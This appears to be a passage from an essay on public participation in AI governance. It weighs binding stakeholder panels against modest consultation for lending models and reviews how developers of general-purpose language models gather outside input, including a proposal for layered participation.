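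Maas and Moreno Inglés want the law to give participation "teeth" by requiring an independent party, trained in stakeholder inclusion, to take part in the design process, advise on whom to invite and check how developers used what people told them. Developers would have to disclose what input they received and what they did with it, and participants could contest the developers' account. The European Union's AI Act falls well short of this, since its recitals say only that deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders" when they assess a system's impact. Maas and Moreno Inglés leave open who would appoint and pay the independent party. This matters because a consultant who depends on banks for future work has a reason not to criticise them.

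They also think that power comes with ownership, and suggest exploring cooperatives and other forms of social ownership. Credit unions, which belong to their members, are perhaps the closest example in lending. A member who was refused a loan could vote for a different board, although savers who preferred cautious lending might outvote her.

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, reaches a similar conclusion from the principle that only people with proper authority should exercise power. For example, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple chose a design for contact-tracing software on phones that protected privacy but could not support the work of human contact tracers. Lazar thinks that even if they struck the right balance, the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democracies. Likewise, drawing on the views of affected people is important but "not sufficient"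 while the company deploying a system makes the final decision.

Lazar would prefer the people to have the final say through democratic institutions. This counts against some ambitious forms of participation as well as modest ones. A panel of 12 applicants with a binding vote would take power from the bank, but nobody elected the panel, and its choices would affect thousands of applicants who had never heard of it.

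### The case for modest consultation

Many practitioners would settle for much less than full participation. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but argued that this was better than nothing. They thought full participation was absurd because participants would have to come to the office for every decision and would no longer "have a life to live".

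There is some evidence that participation can change what gets built. *Participatory AI* (2025), which applies the Scandinavian tradition of participatory design to several cases, reports that early conversations with people in a project called Wikinsert led the team to reject automation and avoid building features nobody wanted. The paper concludes that early participation saves money later, though it is hard to know how much without a matching project that skipped the conversations. In one of the paper's cases, however, the researchers chose the technical methods alone and designed only the interface with participants. Amsterdam removed age from its Smart Check model after its advisers objected, but the city kept the final decision. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) acknowledges that institutions may control who takes part and whether participants' input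 changes anything, but denies that this makes participation irrelevant.

Full control also takes money and time. Maas and Moreno Inglés discuss an objection by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who points out that participation requires both and can produce worse-informed decisions. He thinks it is still justified where power is coercive or has pervasive effects, but argues that AI adds no new coercion. A court that uses a risk score, for example, was already coercive. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI is coercive in a broader sense, because people in modern societies cannot opt out of it when hospitals, banks and courts have all built it into their work. That seems true of AI as a whole, but it supports public control over AI in general better than it supports a binding panel for every system. Maas and Moreno Inglés themselves favour representative groups over involving everyone.

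Delgado and colleagues answer that some participation can be worse than none, if it exploits people or replaces something better. Whether it replaces anything depends on the alternatives. If a law were about to require an independent panel, a bank's two-hour workshop might help defeat the law. If no such law were expected, refusing to attend the workshop would leave applicants with less influence and the bank with worse information. A bank that had to choose between a binding panel and no panel would probably choose no panel.

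Applicants seem to need binding power over explanations only when the bank has a reason to resist what they ask for. Consultation will usually be enough to get a confusing sentence fixed, but perhaps not to get the gap between renters and owners published. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) notes that AI governance frameworks rarely include anything that binds community input to changes in a system. A short list of binding items, covering payment records, comparison groups and differences between groups, would be far less of a burden than giving applicants control over everything. Having legislators write the list would also partly answer Lazar's objection.

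### Who could speak for everyone a general-purpose model affects?

The developer of a large language model, unlike the bank, does not know whom its model affects, because customers may use the same model to summarise medical notes, tutor children and screen loan applications. Nobody can list all of the model's decision subjects or invite a fair sample of them to take part.

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues reviewed how developers of such models had sought outside input. In the most common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. In another, called red teaming, outside experts try to make the model misbehave. The AI company Anthropic went further by asking roughly 1,000 US adults to vote on principles for a model to follow and letting them propose their own. But Anthropic's staff kept the principles with high agreement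 and dropped more divisive ones, such as whether to put the individual or the common good first. This filter removes the questions on which groups disagree most, which may include a minority's main concern.

Suresh and colleagues conclude that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far affected communities can shape a model meant for almost any use. One reason they give is that a few companies control these models and have little incentive to share that control. The other is that people contribute most when they can draw on what they know about a particular setting. A teacher can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom, but much less about whether a model should in general value being respectful over conveying clear intentions.

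Larger samples don't remove the second problem. *Participatory AI?* (Young, 2025) discusses forums that Meta and Stanford University ran with thousands of people around the world. Young admires their scale but finds the results abstract, and worries that the opinions of people with little at stake may dilute those of the people most affected. If 2% of a random sample of 1,000 people had recently been refused a loan, only 20 people could speak from experience about refusal letters. Like the UK citizens' juries, such a sample is better suited to questions of public policy.

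*Habermolt* (2026) describes another answer to the problem of scale, a platform where AI agents deliberate for people who are absent. Each agent interviews its user about their views, and the user can inspect and correct what it produces, so outdated views are less of a problem if the user keeps checking. But an agent can represent only opinions its user has already formed, and few applicants have an opinion about comparison groups until they meet someone whose letter used a different group.

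Suresh and colleagues propose moving much of the participation closer to where people use the model. They describe three layers. The developer maintains the general model, and a shared body sets standards and runs checks for one field, such as healthcare or finance. At each deployment, affected people help decide whether and how to use the model there. The deployment layer matters most for explanations, because the bank decides what instructions to give the model and what to tell the applicant. But if 200 lenders each set up a panel of 12, they would need 2,400 people, many of them answering the same questions. A shared body could settle the common questions, such as whether every letter must show the payment record, and leave local panels to decide matters such as language and whom to phone.

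Their proposal for finance shows how this could go wrong. They imagine hotlines, field tests and working groups that look for unfair patterns when language models help to detect card fraud. The working groups would send their findings to firms through an existing body that sets security standards for the payment card industry, and each firm would decide what the findings meant for its own products. This untested sketch would route cardholders' complaints through an organisation that serves the companies they are complaining about. Suresh and colleagues say that communities, unions or non-profits should own most of these shared bodies. That would be safer, but someone would have to fund them.

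Deployment-level participation also has a technical limit. A bank that uses another company's language model can test it only from outside, so its panel could not be sure that a letter gave the real reason for a refusal. The bank would also have to repeat any tests whenever the provider released a new version. Lenders that bought together could demand advance notice of changes and access for an independent auditor in the contract, but a small bank buying alone would have little chance of getting either.
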